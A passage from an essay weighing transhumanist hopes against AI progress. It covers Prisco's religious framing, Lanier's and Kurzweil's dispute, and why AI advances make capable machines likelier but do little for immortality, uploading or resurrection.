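In #IAmTranshuman's *Giulio Prisco*, Prisco says that future humans will "realize all the promises of religions", and calls this God's plan. He also welcomed e/acc in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) and agreed that people should align themselves with the will of the universe. But he thought that new physics, perhaps very different from today's, would be needed to explain how life and consciousness arise. Because Prisco already describes his vision in religious terms, a critic would do better to ask what this new physics is than to call him religious.

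### Which hopes AI's progress supports

In 2000 Lanier wrote that humans had given "absolutely no evidence" of being able to write software that designs its own successors. That is no longer true, since Claude now does a good deal of Anthropic's work on its successors. Lanier also complained that software "demands perfection in a universe that prefers statistics". This described hand-written programs well, but today's AI systems learn statistical patterns from data, which is a large part of why they succeeded where the older programs failed.

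Kurzweil had the stronger argument here. In 2009 he answered his critics by listing things computers could do that the critics had said they never would, and even the sceptical reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) agreed that incredulity is a weak argument. The list is much longer now. People still disagree about whether AI will improve at a runaway pace, but both sides can cite measurements, so it is hard to argue that the forecast of very capable machines rests on faith. Lanier's complaint about "historical predestination" has held up better. No measurement shows that supersession is inevitable or that it will turn out well, so certainty about either goes beyond the evidence.

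The promise of immortality has gained much less. Nobody has lived longer than Jeanne Calment, who died in 1997 at 122. AI may help biologists find drugs that slow ageing, and Lanier himself guessed that near-immortality would be cheap if information technology got much better. But a 60-year-old who starts taking such a drug in 2027 won't reach 150 until 2117, however capable the AI that designed it. Researchers could look for earlier signs that the drug works, but they would have to trust that those signs predict another 90 years of life.

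Better AI also doesn't settle whether an upload would be the same person, because that question is about identity, not technical ability. AI might help engineers build the scanner, but the patient would still have to take Lanier's second belief on trust. Progress in AI therefore makes powerful machines more likely, but it doesn't make it equally likely that anyone will live for ever inside one. Resurrection is even further off. If a farmer died in 1850 and left no letters, portrait or preserved brain, a superintelligence would have almost nothing to reconstruct him from, and no way to check whether it had brought back the right man.
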